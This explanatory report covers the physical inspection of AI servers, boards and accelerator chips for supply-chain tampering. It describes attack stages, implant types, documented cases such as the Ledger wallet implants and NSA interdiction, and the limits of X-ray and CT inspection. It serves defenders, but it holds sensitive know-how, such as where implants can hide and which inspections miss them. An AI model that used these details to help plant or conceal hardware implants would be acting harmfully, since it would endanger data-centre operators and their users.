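# Physical inspection of chips and servers for tampering

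## What does physical inspection look for, and where can tampering happen?

Physical inspection of computer hardware means examining chips, circuit boards and whole servers for parts that someone has added, swapped or altered. Inspectors use X-rays, microscopes, material analysis and electrical measurements. Factories use much the same instruments to find bad solder joints and cracked chips, and electronics buyers use them to catch fakes. Tampering is harder to detect because whoever made the change wanted it to pass inspection.

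Hardware needs physical inspection because software cannot verify what lies beneath it. A malicious circuit in a processor sits below the operating system and any program that searches for intruders. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that someone able to change a chip during manufacturing can build in a backdoor that defeats every other protection. Their preliminary draft standard, written for AI companies that expect attacks by the most capable states, requires physical inspection of critical hardware.

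### The server, from the case down to the silicon

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, the chips (often graphics processors) that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the dense packing of accelerators in each server and rack as a defining feature of AI data centres. Exact sizes vary by product, but the orders of magnitude below hold for most of them.

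The chassis is a metal case about half a metre wide that slides into a rack. It holds power supplies, cooling, cables, network cards and one or more boards. Nearly all of these parts are centimetres in size, so a technician can check most of them with a screwdriver and a photograph of a correct machine. The exceptions are sealed units such as power supplies and thick cable connectors, which have enough room inside to hide a small circuit.

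A board is a laminated sheet of resin, glass fibre and copper with components soldered to it. Copper tracks roughly a tenth of a millimetre wide carry the signals. A server board has a dozen or more layers of these tracks, most of them inside the sheet and hidden from cameras. The smallest components are less than a millimetre long, and a main board has thousands of them.

One of the chips on that board is the baseboard management controller, a separate computer a couple of centimetres across that administrators use to run the machine remotely. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it works independently of the server's operating system, on its own management network, and can switch the machine on and off, change start-up settings and install firmware, the software that a device keeps in its own memory chips and needs in order to run. An attacker may therefore gain more from one wire to this chip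 than from an elaborate circuit in the accelerator.

The accelerator comes as a package, a housing several centimetres across that holds one or more dies. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Solder balls about half a millimetre across join the package to the board, and inside the package, much finer bumps, tens of micrometres across, join the dies to the layer under them. As Guo and Tomlinson note, the same package also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each stack consists of memory dies ground down to tens of micrometres thick, with vertical connections a few micrometres wide running through them. An ordinary server's main memory plugs into a socket in plain view, but to examine high-bandwidth memory an inspector has to see through a lid and several layers of silicon.

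The accelerator's main die is about the size of a postage stamp and carries on the order of a hundred billion transistors. Its narrowest wires are 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Manufacturers call each generation of chips a process node and name it by a length, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. A smaller number means denser circuits, though on recent nodes it no longer matches any measurable dimension on the chip. Showing the wires on the die requires a resolution several thousand times finer than what is just enough to show the tracks on a board.

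### Who could alter a part, and when

Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) observe in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that component suppliers, board makers and integrators each control a part for only some of its life, and that none of them sees all of it. How each could tamper with the hardware depends on whether they work on components, boards or whole systems.

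**Design.** Chip designers combine their own circuits with ready-made blocks from other firms to produce a layout file, which specifies the shapes the factory must make on each layer. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of tampered sensors, lists malicious insiders as a threat at this stage because they can change circuit parameters or component choices. *Analyzing the Attack Surface and Threats of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* (2024) also lists outside vendors of circuit blocks. Changes made during design become part of the layout file, so comparing the finished chip with that file won't reveal them.

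**Fabrication.** The foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, turns the layout file into masks, the stencils that print each layer, and can change what they print. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022; NIST SP 800-161) describes a hypothetical case in which a state pressures a foundry in its territory to plant a weakness. In that scenario, the state would need to understand what the part is for and have significant access to it or its design. These requirements offer little protection for an AI accelerator, because the foundry already has the layout file and the chip company says on its website what the chip is for.

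**Packaging.** A plant that may belong to another company cuts the wafer into dies, stacks the memory and seals the package. Its staff could add a die or swap one before the lid goes on.

During assembly, the board maker etches the tracks and solders on the components. According to *SenTrojan*, a compromised assembler can replace a component, add a small circuit or alter the tracks. To change every board, the attacker usually has to alter the board's design files first, because the production line works from them.

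**Shipping.** Carriers and warehouses hold finished machines for days, and an attacker can open a chassis in minutes. Boyens and colleagues suggest randomly varying delivery companies and routes, and sending critical parts to a trusted depot so that no one can tell from the paperwork who will use them. Both measures are meant to stop an attacker from targeting a particular customer's shipment.

**Repair.** Tampered parts can enter a machine as replacements for as long as it runs. Hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so replacements arrive often. Thummala and colleagues add that a spare part's origin can be harder to establish than that of a part used in original production.

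Tampering is easier to hide early in the supply chain and easier to target later. A foundry can make a change that hardly anyone could find, but its masks print the same pattern on every chip, so the change reaches thousands of customers, any of whom might discover it. Someone who intercepts a shipment can choose the victim, but they work with a soldering iron, and changes at that scale show up clearly on X-rays.

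### Five kinds of change

Inspectors mostly look for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuitry, and implants, which are malicious components added to a board, package, cable or server. For inspection, it helps to divide tampering into finer categories based on what it physically changes.

| Change | Rough size of the difference | Stages with the best opportunity |
|---|---|---|
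| Component added to a board | A millimetre or more | Board design, assembly, shipping, repair |
| Component substituted | Possibly none on the outside | Assembly, shipping, repair |
| Board wiring altered | A tenth of a millimetre | Board design and manufacture; surface tracks also later |
| Something added inside a package | Tens of micrometres to several millimetres | Packaging |
| Circuitry altered on the die | Nanometres to micrometres, or no change of shape | Chip design, fabrication |

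An added component needs power and a connection to a signal worth reading or changing, which limits where it can go. *Analyzing the Attack Surface and Threats of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* cites TPM Genie, a device that sits between a computer and its Trusted Platform Module (the chip that guards its cryptographic keys) and attacks the module from there. In principle, an added component is the easiest change to find, because it is on the board but not in the design.

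A substituted component takes the place of the original, so the number of parts stays the same, and it has the same outline and printed markings. Inspectors can detect it only by examining its internal structure, material or electrical behaviour.

Altered wiring means a track that someone has cut, joined to another or rerouted. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) sorts board changes partly by the layer they affect and says that adding components or altering tracks is feasible even after a board is complete. Surface tracks are easy to reach, but to reroute a buried one, an attacker realistically has to act while the manufacturer is still pressing the layers together.

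Adding a part inside a chip package resembles both board-level and chip-level tampering. The added part may be a whole die, which is large for microelectronics, but the package hides it from anyone who inspects only the board.

Changes to the die have attracted the most research. A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger, which waits for some condition, and a payload, which then does the harm. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) distinguishes three ways for a foundry to insert a Trojan into a sound layout: add circuitry, replace little-noticed logic, or only remove components or wires so that the circuit behaves differently. Adding circuitry is difficult because the attacker has to find empty room on the layer that holds the transistors, then run a wire through already crowded wiring to a signal that matters for security.

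Some Trojans add no shapes to the chip. One known kind changes the dopants, the impurities that determine how a region of silicon conducts, and leaves the wiring unchanged. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes a related group, parametric Trojans, which a foundry can create by adjusting its process recipes. In both cases, a photograph of the wiring would match the design.

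A chip's die is hard to alter once it has been packaged. An attacker must open the package, strip layers and rework structures at the nanometre scale, which *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* describes as requiring significant resources. A state has those resources, but buying or bribing access to an earlier stage looks cheaper.

### Counterfeits and altered firmware

A counterfeit part is one the seller misrepresents, such as a recycled chip sold as new or a chip with a false label. It need not be malicious. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* gives the example of remarked chips, where the seller replaces the lettering on the package or die to claim a higher grade. Counterfeiters sell in bulk to make money, while a saboteur may need only one altered part in the right machine.

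In SP 800-161, Boyens and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how easily counterfeits can enter a system. The system uses over 1,000 copies of a $200 telecommunications part that the original maker has discontinued, and about a tenth of them need replacing each year. Staff buy look-alikes, test one, and store the rest. If each counterfeit lasts two years, up to 200 are in service before the first one fails. Boyens and colleagues expect these early failures to expose the fraud eventually, but a well-made implant would be unlikely to fail early because the attacker wants it to last.

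Firmware attacks change stored data but not the hardware, so a memory chip holding malicious code has the same shape, weight and materials as one holding the correct code, and the two look the same in an ordinary X-ray image. The usual defences are to read out the memory and compare it with the correct code, or to use attestation, in which a device proves cryptographically its identity and which firmware it is running. Thummala and colleagues consider such changes most likely during programming, repair and refurbishment, when legitimate reprogramming can hide them. An attacker can also combine hardware and firmware attacks. For example, an implant beside the management controller might exist only to rewrite the controller's firmware, in which case either inspecting the board or checking the code could reveal the attack.

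### What an inspector compares, and how often the test errs

Almost every inspection compares the item being inspected with a trusted one, called the golden reference, which can be a sample, an image, a measurement or a design file. For their reference, Thummala and colleagues recorded the power that untampered microcontrollers drew while running a set program. They trained a model on those recordings and used it to flag devices that departed from the pattern. Power use is a side channel, a physical by-product of computation that reveals what a chip is doing.

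According to the same paper, reading an image of a chip without a reference is subjective and prone to error. A reference is often hard to get. A data centre that buys accelerators does not normally receive the layout file, which the maker guards closely. It can compare one purchased unit with another, which will expose a unit that someone altered in transit. But if the foundry changed the masks, all the units will have the same fault, and comparing them will not reveal it.

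In a destructive test, the laboratory opens the package, removes the die's layers and photographs them, which gives excellent evidence about that chip but leaves it unusable. Whether the evidence applies to other chips depends on the attack. A change in the masks will show up in any sample, while a single chip swapped in a warehouse will show up only if the laboratory happens to pick it. Non-destructive tests, including radiography (a two-dimensional X-ray image) and most electrical measurements, leave the part usable, so an operator could in principle apply them to every machine. Thummala and colleagues say the strongest methods, including three-dimensional X-ray scans and destructive reverse engineering, take days to weeks per device. They write that routine functional checks are quick but offer negligible protection against a change that leaves normal inputs and outputs unaltered.

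How good a test is depends on its detection rate, which is the share of tampered items it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of untampered items it flags. Because tampering is presumably rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged items are untampered. Suppose five boards out of 10,000 carry an implant, and a test has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It will flag four or five of the bad boards and about 200 good ones, and someone then has to examine all the flagged boards by a slower method.

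Published detection rates may not hold against a real attacker, because researchers typically measure them on Trojans that they built or chose themselves. An attacker who knows the test can design a Trojan to evade it. The detection rate against such an attacker matters most, but nobody can measure it directly.

### What the SL5 draft requires

"SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The standard assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people working for years with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, a budget of up to $1 billion, and a state's infrastructure and long-established access. None of the stages above, including the foundry,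 can be assumed safe from such an adversary.

The standard builds on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adds its own guidance to selected entries. Inspection falls under control SR-10, which calls for an organisation to inspect systems or components for tampering at random, at a set frequency, or when there are signs of a need, such as a change of packaging, factory location or seller. The organisation decides which components to inspect and how often. NIST's discussion of the control is about equipment that has left the organisation's premises, including devices that staff bring back from high-risk places, so it fits laptops better than racks of accelerators.

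In a single sentence, Thiergart and colleagues also call for physical inspection of critical hardware components before first use and periodically afterwards, with "techniques such as radiographic examination, material analysis, and electrical testing". They cite SP 800-161 as the guidance to apply but don't specify how often to repeat the inspections.

The citation supports the call for inspection but not the three techniques, which the SL5 draft itself adds as methods for SR-10. The SR-10 entry in SP 800-161 calls for inspection before use and periodically thereafter. Under it, enterprises should cover at least their critical systems, choose them by analyzing which parts matter most, and write inspection into their suppliers' contracts. The entry names no technique. Elsewhere in the same guide, the remedy for the discontinued telecommunications part includes digital imaging by trained staff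 and "sample electrical testing", but these are meant to detect counterfeits. X-rays appear in SP 800-53 under a different control, SR-5(2), which covers assessments before a purchase is accepted and includes "visual, x-ray, or magnetic particle inspections" in a long list of options. (Magnetic particle inspection finds cracks in iron and steel, so the list was plainly not written with chips in mind.) None of these passages mentions material analysis.

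Neither NIST's SR-10 text nor the draft's addition to it specifies a detection rate or the smallest change an inspection must be able to find. An operator could meet the wording of the requirement by X-raying each board, running a few electrical checks and analysing a sample of solder, and still miss changes made to the die by an adversary with a billion dollars.

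## What hardware tampering has been found in practice?

Thieves, counterfeiters and hobbyists produced most of the tampered hardware that has been opened and shown in public. Evidence of tampering by states comes mostly from leaked documents and anonymous sources. Nobody has publicly shown a malicious part taken from a working server, although the most famous report of hardware tampering describes such a part.

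### Implants that people have taken apart

The best-documented implants were found in 2025 and 2026 in hardware wallets, pocket-sized devices that store the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. On 9 October 2026, thieves drained the accounts of people who had bought Ledger wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorised Malaysian reseller. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, cites an estimate by the research company Bitquery that the thieves took about $102 million from about 315 accounts.

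Ledger's researchers examined the affected wallets and found an added component that read the screen. According to Martin (2026), in *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases*, the component captured the 24-word recovery phrase during set-up and sent it out over the mobile network. A thief needs only that phrase to take the money. The wallet's security chip was intact, so Ledger warned that tampered wallets may still pass its authenticity check. Server attestation has the same gap because it can prove that a chip is genuine, but not that nobody has soldered something next to it.

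Opening the case was enough to find these implants. Joe Grand, a hardware hacker, found several and notified Ledger in March 2026. After taking one apart, he advised owners to compare the inside of their device with known-good pictures, which are about the cheapest golden reference available (Grand, 2026, *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*). Grand and other researchers told Zetter that the newer implants are harder to spot.

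The first public warning was a Reddit post in August 2025, fourteen months before the theft, but few owners checked their wallets in between. Zetter spoke to a German who bought his wallet in August 2026 and took it apart only after the news broke. He found an implant, bought a second wallet from another shop in the same chain, and found an implant in that one too. People started looking because money had gone missing, a sign that an implant built for spying would not have produced.

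EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026) reports that by 30 November Ledger had confirmed tampered devices outside Southeast Asia and was still investigating in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Trezor, a competitor, had found implants in three of its own wallets, all from CryptoBilis. Nobody had identified the culprits. It is also unclear at what stage the tampering happened. Ledger suggested that resellers had bought from illegitimate sources or restocked returned wallets, while the German buyer suspects Ledger's own supply chain. Even when investigators can examine a device, they may be unable to tell where in the supply chain someone tampered with it.

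Grand describes an older fraud involving Trezor wallets sold on a Russian marketplace. Someone had replaced the main microcontroller with one running malicious code, so the wallet supplied recovery phrases from a fixed list that the thieves already had.

### Modchips, skimmers and counterfeits

Game-console modification chips, or modchips, are parts that owners add to their own consoles to run copied games or homemade software. In *SoK*, a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor trace how hobbyists used modchips to take over the processors of the first two Xbox generations, often keeping pace with Microsoft's fixes. *SoK* reports no known modchip for the next console, the Xbox One, and argues that better design would have prevented most of the attacks it reviews. Modchips show that someone on a hobbyist's budget can take control of a processor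 through the surrounding board, but they aren't evidence that such tampering would get past an inspector, because the person who installs one has no reason to hide it.

Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, writes in Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?* that people in his field see card skimmers, keystroke loggers and modchips "all the time", but he gives no figures. Card skimmers copy payment cards as customers use them, and they only have to escape the notice of a customer in a hurry.

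His list also includes counterfeit bypass devices, which are parts added to help a fake product pass as genuine. He thinks nearly every published picture of a "hardware implant" shows one of these. He therefore advises anyone who finds an unexpected part to rule out an engineering or business reason first (outdated documents, a repaired board error, a compatible replacement chip), then a profit motive, and only then to consider spying. On this view, most true alarms in a data centre will come from people seeking profit. When an inspection flags a strange chip, the difference is real, but someone still has to work out whether it matters.

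### Interception by the US National Security Agency

There is good evidence that a state has tampered with computer equipment in transit, but it consists of documents. The ANT catalogue, a leaked US government document named after a unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), lists hardware implants available to American intelligence. Harrison and colleagues report that agents installed some of them by intercepting equipment on its way to the customer, altering it and sending it on, a practice called "interdiction".

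The catalogue describes implants with a wide range of effects. One loaded malicious software onto a server's processor through a connection that engineers use for debugging. Others sat in USB cables or network sockets, where they could inject commands or traffic, and used radio to reach computers that had no internet connection. Some only broadcast the sound in the room or marked a location. Hobbyists later built versions of several implants in a project called the NSA Playset, so the described effects are credible. The catalogue doesn't show how many shipments the agency opened, and outsiders can't infer that from the number of implants that customers have found and made public.

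Nearly all of these implants were separate parts in or on a board, socket or cable, large enough that an inspector has a fair chance of seeing them. One exception replaced a hard drive's firmware, which a photograph would not show. States have also tampered with devices during production, as with the pagers carried by Hezbollah members that exploded in 2024.

### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

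The clearest case of parts being added to AI hardware involves American law enforcement. Reuters reported in August 2025 (republished as Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025) that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought might end up in China illegally. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice. Five others in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips.

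Most of the trackers were in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers, however, had trackers about the size of a smartphone on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers. None of the sources suggested that a tracker read or altered data on a machine. The method dates back to at least 1985, when customs officers intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed. Companies sometimes consent to the tracking and sometimes don't know about it. Dell said it was unaware of any such government initiative. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products.

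Recipients of diverted servers searched for trackers by hand. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly inspected the servers, and a third person had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers. An affidavit in a US smuggling case quotes one conspirator instructing another about servers with Nvidia chips: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it". Such accounts of people inspecting AI servers because they expect to find something are rare. The inspections worked at least some of the time, but their success rate is unknown because a reseller who missed a tracker would have nothing to report.

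Someone who can put a tracker inside a boxed server without the buyer noticing could put something else there. So although the trackers were harmless to the computers, they are better evidence than the consoles and wallets about the attack stages that matter to a data centre.

### The disputed case: Bloomberg's server implants

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg reported that Amazon, Apple and others had found malicious chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro. Hackaday's *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018) summarised the claim that the factory had added the chips during manufacture, among hundreds of tiny legitimate components, and that a security contractor in Canada had found one on servers from Elemental Technologies, which Amazon bought in 2015. Bloomberg described the chips as not much bigger than a grain of rice and said they attacked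 the baseboard management controller.

According to ADMIN Magazine's *Chinese Spy Chip in US Servers?*, Amazon denied having known of malicious chips or modified hardware when it acquired Elemental, and Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server. Supermicro said it knew of no such investigation.

Outside experts could not settle the matter because they had nothing to examine. The security firm NCC Group wrote in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* that the article lacked the technical detail needed to reconstruct the attack. Harrison and colleagues agree, although Harrison works for Bloomberg L.P., the news service's parent company. To test whether the story was plausible, they looked at what other researchers had built. Trammell Hudson demonstrated that a part on the board could alter the controller's firmware while the controller was loading it. The stored copy would stay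 correct, so an auditor who read out the memory chip would see nothing wrong. His demonstration shows that the reported effect is possible, but it is not evidence that anyone did this to Supermicro's customers.

A second Bloomberg report that month had a named witness, Yossi Appleboum of the security firm Sepio, who said his team had found an implant in a client's server. According to DV Hardware, the client's security team removed the server, after which Sepio could not analyse the chip further. Supermicro denied knowledge of this implant too. In 2021 Bloomberg published a longer article that relied more on former officials, some of them named, and Supermicro again rejected the story. Eight years after the first report, nobody has published a specimen, X-ray image or firmware dump from any of the alleged implants.

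### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the risk that its H20 chips contained backdoors allowing remote access or control. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. It had designed the H20, an accelerator, for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In August, China urged its firms to avoid the chip, according to the headline of the Hoover Institution's *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban*.

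The regulator published no inspection results, and Nvidia's denial isn't inspection evidence either, so this remains a suspicion. It had an obvious political background, since the White House and both houses of Congress had proposed making chip firms add location verification to their products, and China had criticised the idea. A backdoor of this kind would also be among the hardest to prove by physical inspection, because it would be part of the design and present in every H20.

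### What the lack of finds in servers proves

FitzPatrick wrote, after Bloomberg's first article, that "we've never actually seen deployed hardware backdoors in servers". His opinion deserves weight because he says in Securing Hardware's *Hardware Implants* that he has looked for backdoors in several reviews of server hardware. He also admits that he profits when people worry about hardware security, so he has a commercial reason to say the opposite. The wallet implants of 2025 and 2026 don't contradict him, since his statement was about servers.

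The lack of reported implants is weak evidence if few people have looked. By his account, a server motherboard has around ten components with firmware, a hundred other active ones and a thousand passive ones, and a thorough search has to cover them all. The work destroys the board and costs six or perhaps seven figures. Suppose, for illustration, that specialists around the world have examined 200 randomly chosen boards this way and would have recognised any implant. Even at $100,000 each, the bottom of that range, the work would have cost $20 million. If one board in 100 carried an implant, the specialists would have had only a 13% chance of finding none, so finding none would be evidence against a rate that high. If one in 1,000 did, the chance of finding none would be 82%. It would be higher still if a state picked its victims, since it might alter only five boards out of millions.

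A discovered implant may also go unreported. A company may not want to alarm its customers, and an intelligence agency may prefer to watch the implant. The public record can change quickly once people start opening cases. Within days of Ledger's announcement, for example, owners and researchers reported implants in two more of its wallet models.

The lack of further findings counts against Bloomberg's story as published, which described implants added at the factory to servers used by numerous companies. A Hacker News commenter made the usual objection that, with so much Supermicro equipment around, other evidence should have shown up. FitzPatrick would reply that nobody published what to look for, since the pictured chip was only representative. Even so, if a widely sold board had an extra part, a few curious owners should notice it by comparing theirs with a photograph of a clean one. A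 mass campaign now looks unlikely, but it remains entirely possible that a handful of machines were altered at chosen targets.

### Which kind of change is likeliest?

Attackers often don't need to touch the hardware. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that in August 2026 the security firm runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in server management controllers from most of the big makers and counted 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet. The same month, *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* (Baines, 2026) described a router bought on Amazon whose firmware contained a hidden internet address. After taking over that address, the researchers received connections from hundreds of routers, almost all in China. Baines calls the code an implant, although it involved no added hardware.

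Substituted components are probably the most common hardware alteration by number, because counterfeiters work in bulk. Deliberate attacks on the user most likely involve an added component, as in most of the wallet cases, the skimmers, most of the NSA catalogue and, if it happened, the Bloomberg case. Altered wiring mostly accompanies an added part. Tampering inside a chip's package is rare, although Xbox hobbyists drilled into a sealed chip to cut a wire that protected its memory. Nobody has publicly confirmed a Trojan on the die of a chip in service.

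That order partly reflects what people can see with the case open. It also fits the attacker's costs. Harrison and colleagues estimate that features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, and the tools for tampering with them are correspondingly cheaper. A state with a billion dollars could afford to tamper with the die, but it would have little reason to start there as long as a part added to the board or a flaw in the firmware gave it the same access.

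## What can X-rays reveal in a circuit board or a packaged chip?

An X-ray machine can in principle show a component soldered underneath a chip, a track inside a board or a second die under a package lid, all of which are hidden from a camera. This is possible because resin, plastic and silicon let most X-rays through, while copper and solder stop more of them. How well it works depends on how much metal the attacker added and how much legitimate metal lies in the way.

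### How the image forms

In an X-ray tube, a beam of electrons strikes a metal target, and X-rays spread out in a cone from the spot where it lands. They cross the object and reach a flat detector, which records how many arrive at each pixel. The image is a shadow, and moving the object closer to the source makes the shadow larger. The geometric magnification is

*M* = (distance from source to detector) ÷ (distance from source to object).

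The width of the X-ray source limits how much detail magnification can reveal. At magnification *M*, a spot of width *f* blurs every edge in the object by *f*(*M* − 1) on the detector. Dividing by *M* gives the blur on the scale of the object, *f*(1 − 1/*M*), which approaches *f* as *M* grows. A tube with a 5 µm spot therefore can't separate details much finer than 5 µm, however close the board is to it. With a smaller spot, the tube has to run at lower power to avoid damaging the target, so each exposure takes longer.

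Contrast comes from attenuation. A beam of intensity *I*₀ that crosses a thickness *x* of some material comes out with intensity

*I* = *I*₀ · exp(−*μx*),

where *μ* measures how strongly the material absorbs or scatters X-rays of a given energy. NIST publishes tables of *μ* divided by density. At 100 kiloelectronvolts (keV), an energy in the usual range for electronics, the table gives 0.4584 cm²/g for copper. Multiplying by copper's density of 8.96 g/cm³ gives *μ* = 4.11 per centimetre. A copper layer 100 µm thick then removes 1 − exp(−0.0411), or about 4% of the beam. The same calculation for silicon gives 0.4%.

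| Material in the beam | Share removed at 50 keV | Share removed at 100 keV |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, 100 µm | 21% | 4.0% |
| Silicon, 100 µm | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Aluminium, 10 mm | 63% | 37% |
| Copper, 10 mm | practically all | 98% |

Lower-energy X-rays give better contrast, but thick metal stops them. A real tube emits a mixture of energies, so these figures are only a guide. Solder is mostly tin, which absorbs X-rays more strongly than copper does, so solder balls are usually the darkest small objects in the image.

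Whether a 0.4% difference is visible depends on noise. X-rays arrive at random, so the count in a pixel that records *N* of them fluctuates by about 1/√*N*. Asadizanjani, Shahbazmohamadi and colleagues (2015), in *Non-destructive PCB Reverse Engineering Using X-ray Micro Computed Tomography*, needed at least 5,000 counts per pixel for a clear image. If each count is one X-ray, the noise is 1.4%, which hides the silicon but not the copper. Showing the silicon layer as clearly as the copper would take an exposure about 90 times longer, because the number of X-rays needed grows with the inverse square of the contrast.

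Software can do better by averaging over the thousands of pixels that an extra die covers. But a memory die 50 µm thick absorbs only as much as 5 µm of copper, so a slightly uneven lid could produce the same difference. The metal bumps or wires that connect an extra die are usually what reveal it.

### From a single shadow to a three-dimensional image

Radiography takes one such image, often in seconds. According to NASA's *3D Xray CT for BGA CGA Workmanship Defect Detection*, X-rays are especially useful for finding faulty wire bonds inside a package, missing elements, and voids and bridges in solder joints. Visual inspection is far better for some other solder faults, including microcracks. X-rays therefore suit a search for tampering fairly well, since an implant is an extra object, not a crack.

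A radiograph doesn't show depth, because everything along the beam overlaps in the image. On a board with 16 copper layers, a suspicious line could belong to any of them. Packages with stacked chips have the same problem. I-Connect007 gives the example of a void in the heat-conducting material between chips, which is easy to see in a flat image but impossible to assign to a level.

Computed tomography (CT) solves this by rotating the object and taking X-ray views from many angles. Each view records the total attenuation along every line from source to detector, and an algorithm uses all the views to calculate the attenuation in each small cube of the object. The inspector can then look at one layer at a time. A typical scan uses 500 to 1,500 views and takes several hours, including the computation (Sobolewski, Koblah and Forte, 2025, *A Framework for PCB Design File Reconstruction from X-ray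 CT Annotations*).

Circuit boards are hard to scan with CT because they are wide and flat. A beam passing through the face of a board crosses only tens of micrometres of copper in each layer, but a beam entering from the edge has to cross centimetres of it, and almost nothing gets through. High magnification also requires the board to be close to the source, where a wide board lacks room to turn fully. Walker (2022), in *Printed Wiring Assemblies (PWA) and Counterfeit Detection using Non-Destructive X-ray CT Analysis*, describes this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, where an 11 by 16 inch board could turn through only about 275 degrees at the required resolution.

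Laminography avoids edge-on views. The source and detector circle the board at a slant, so the beam always enters through a face. Features in the chosen layer stay in the same place from view to view while those above and below it shift, so combining the views keeps that layer sharp and blurs the others. The board can lie flat and close to the source, but the missing side views make depth less precise, and a dense object in one layer can leave a faint false image in neighbouring layers.

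### Resolution costs area and time

Asadizanjani and colleagues used a commercial laboratory scanner with a pixel size adjustable from 0.3 to 62 µm. Its detector had about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, so the field of view was about six centimetres wide at the coarsest setting and a third of a millimetre wide at the finest. Finer settings also require a more distant detector, which collects fewer X-rays and so needs longer exposures.

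They scanned their boards at a pixel size of 49.2 µm, which makes a track 0.1 mm wide about two pixels across. Each scan covered 5 by 5 cm and used 3,201 views. A 10 by 15 cm board needed six scans, which software stitched together. They list a total time of 4.23 hours, which must be for one scan, because six scans would take more than six hours even at their shortest exposure of 1.2 seconds per view. The whole board therefore took about a day.

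At the 49.2 µm setting, Walker's larger board would need scans of around fifty areas, taking nearly nine days. That setting would also have been too coarse for Walker, who needed a resolution of 12 to 16 µm to measure copper rings only 25 µm wide around the plated holes. Walker therefore concentrated on a dense region around one programmable chip. An inspector who wants fine detail has to decide in advance where an attacker would put the change. Factory machines are quicker because they produce coarser images. The later discussion of repeat inspections covers how many whole servers an operator could scan.

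### Recovering the wiring and comparing it

The golden reference for a board can be a scan of an untampered copy or the board's Gerber files, the design files that specify the copper on each layer. A server buyer would have to get the Gerber files from the manufacturer. With either reference, software rotates, shifts and scales one image to align it with the other, then marks the differences.

Asadizanjani and colleagues used CT to capture all the tracks and vias (the plated holes that connect layers) on a four-layer board of their own design, and checked the result against the design files. They could also tell whether a via was connected to an inner copper plane, because unconnected vias had a dark gap of insulation around them. A malicious connection to the plane would close that gap.

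Their second board, a commercial six-layer one, was harder. When they scanned it with its components in place, the solder and metal connectors created false patterns that obstructed automatic processing. They got better results after removing the components with a hot-air gun and scanning it again. The data came to more than 60 gigabytes, and labelling the copper still required a brushing tool. Nobody would strip a server board this way and then put it into service, so the cleaner scan is possible only for a sample the operator is willing to lose, or for bare boards before assembly.

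Sobolewski and colleagues wrote a program for the next step, turning labelled scans into a file that board-design software can open. They developed it on one layer of a test board and ran it unchanged on two more. On the first layer, it rebuilt 38 tracks accurately but had trouble connecting very short ones. People had labelled the pads by hand.

The program also simplifies what it finds. It rounds the direction of each track to the nearest 45 degrees, since most boards follow that rule, and draws every via as a circle running through the whole board, even though some on the test board were octagonal. This is sensible for replacing an obsolete board but risky for finding tampering, because it could erase a small irregularity that an attacker introduced. An inspector should compare the raw image as well as the simplified design.

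Walker compared a 16-layer board with both an untampered copy and its Gerber design files. The comparison showed a broken track, a copper ring narrower than the required 25 µm, and a rotation of about half a degree and a shift of roughly 25 to 75 µm between the board and the design. These flaws came from poor workmanship, not tampering, though Walker points out that a counterfeit could show the same signs. The shift is nearly the width of a fine track. Software that flagged every difference of that size would reject many untampered boards, but ignoring such differences would let an attacker move a track by the same amount undetected.

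None of these three experiments tested a deliberately altered board. According to Harrison and colleagues, researchers have investigated using X-rays to find components hidden between the layers of a board. A buried chip would need connections, which would be easier to see in a layer-by-layer comparison than the chip's silicon.

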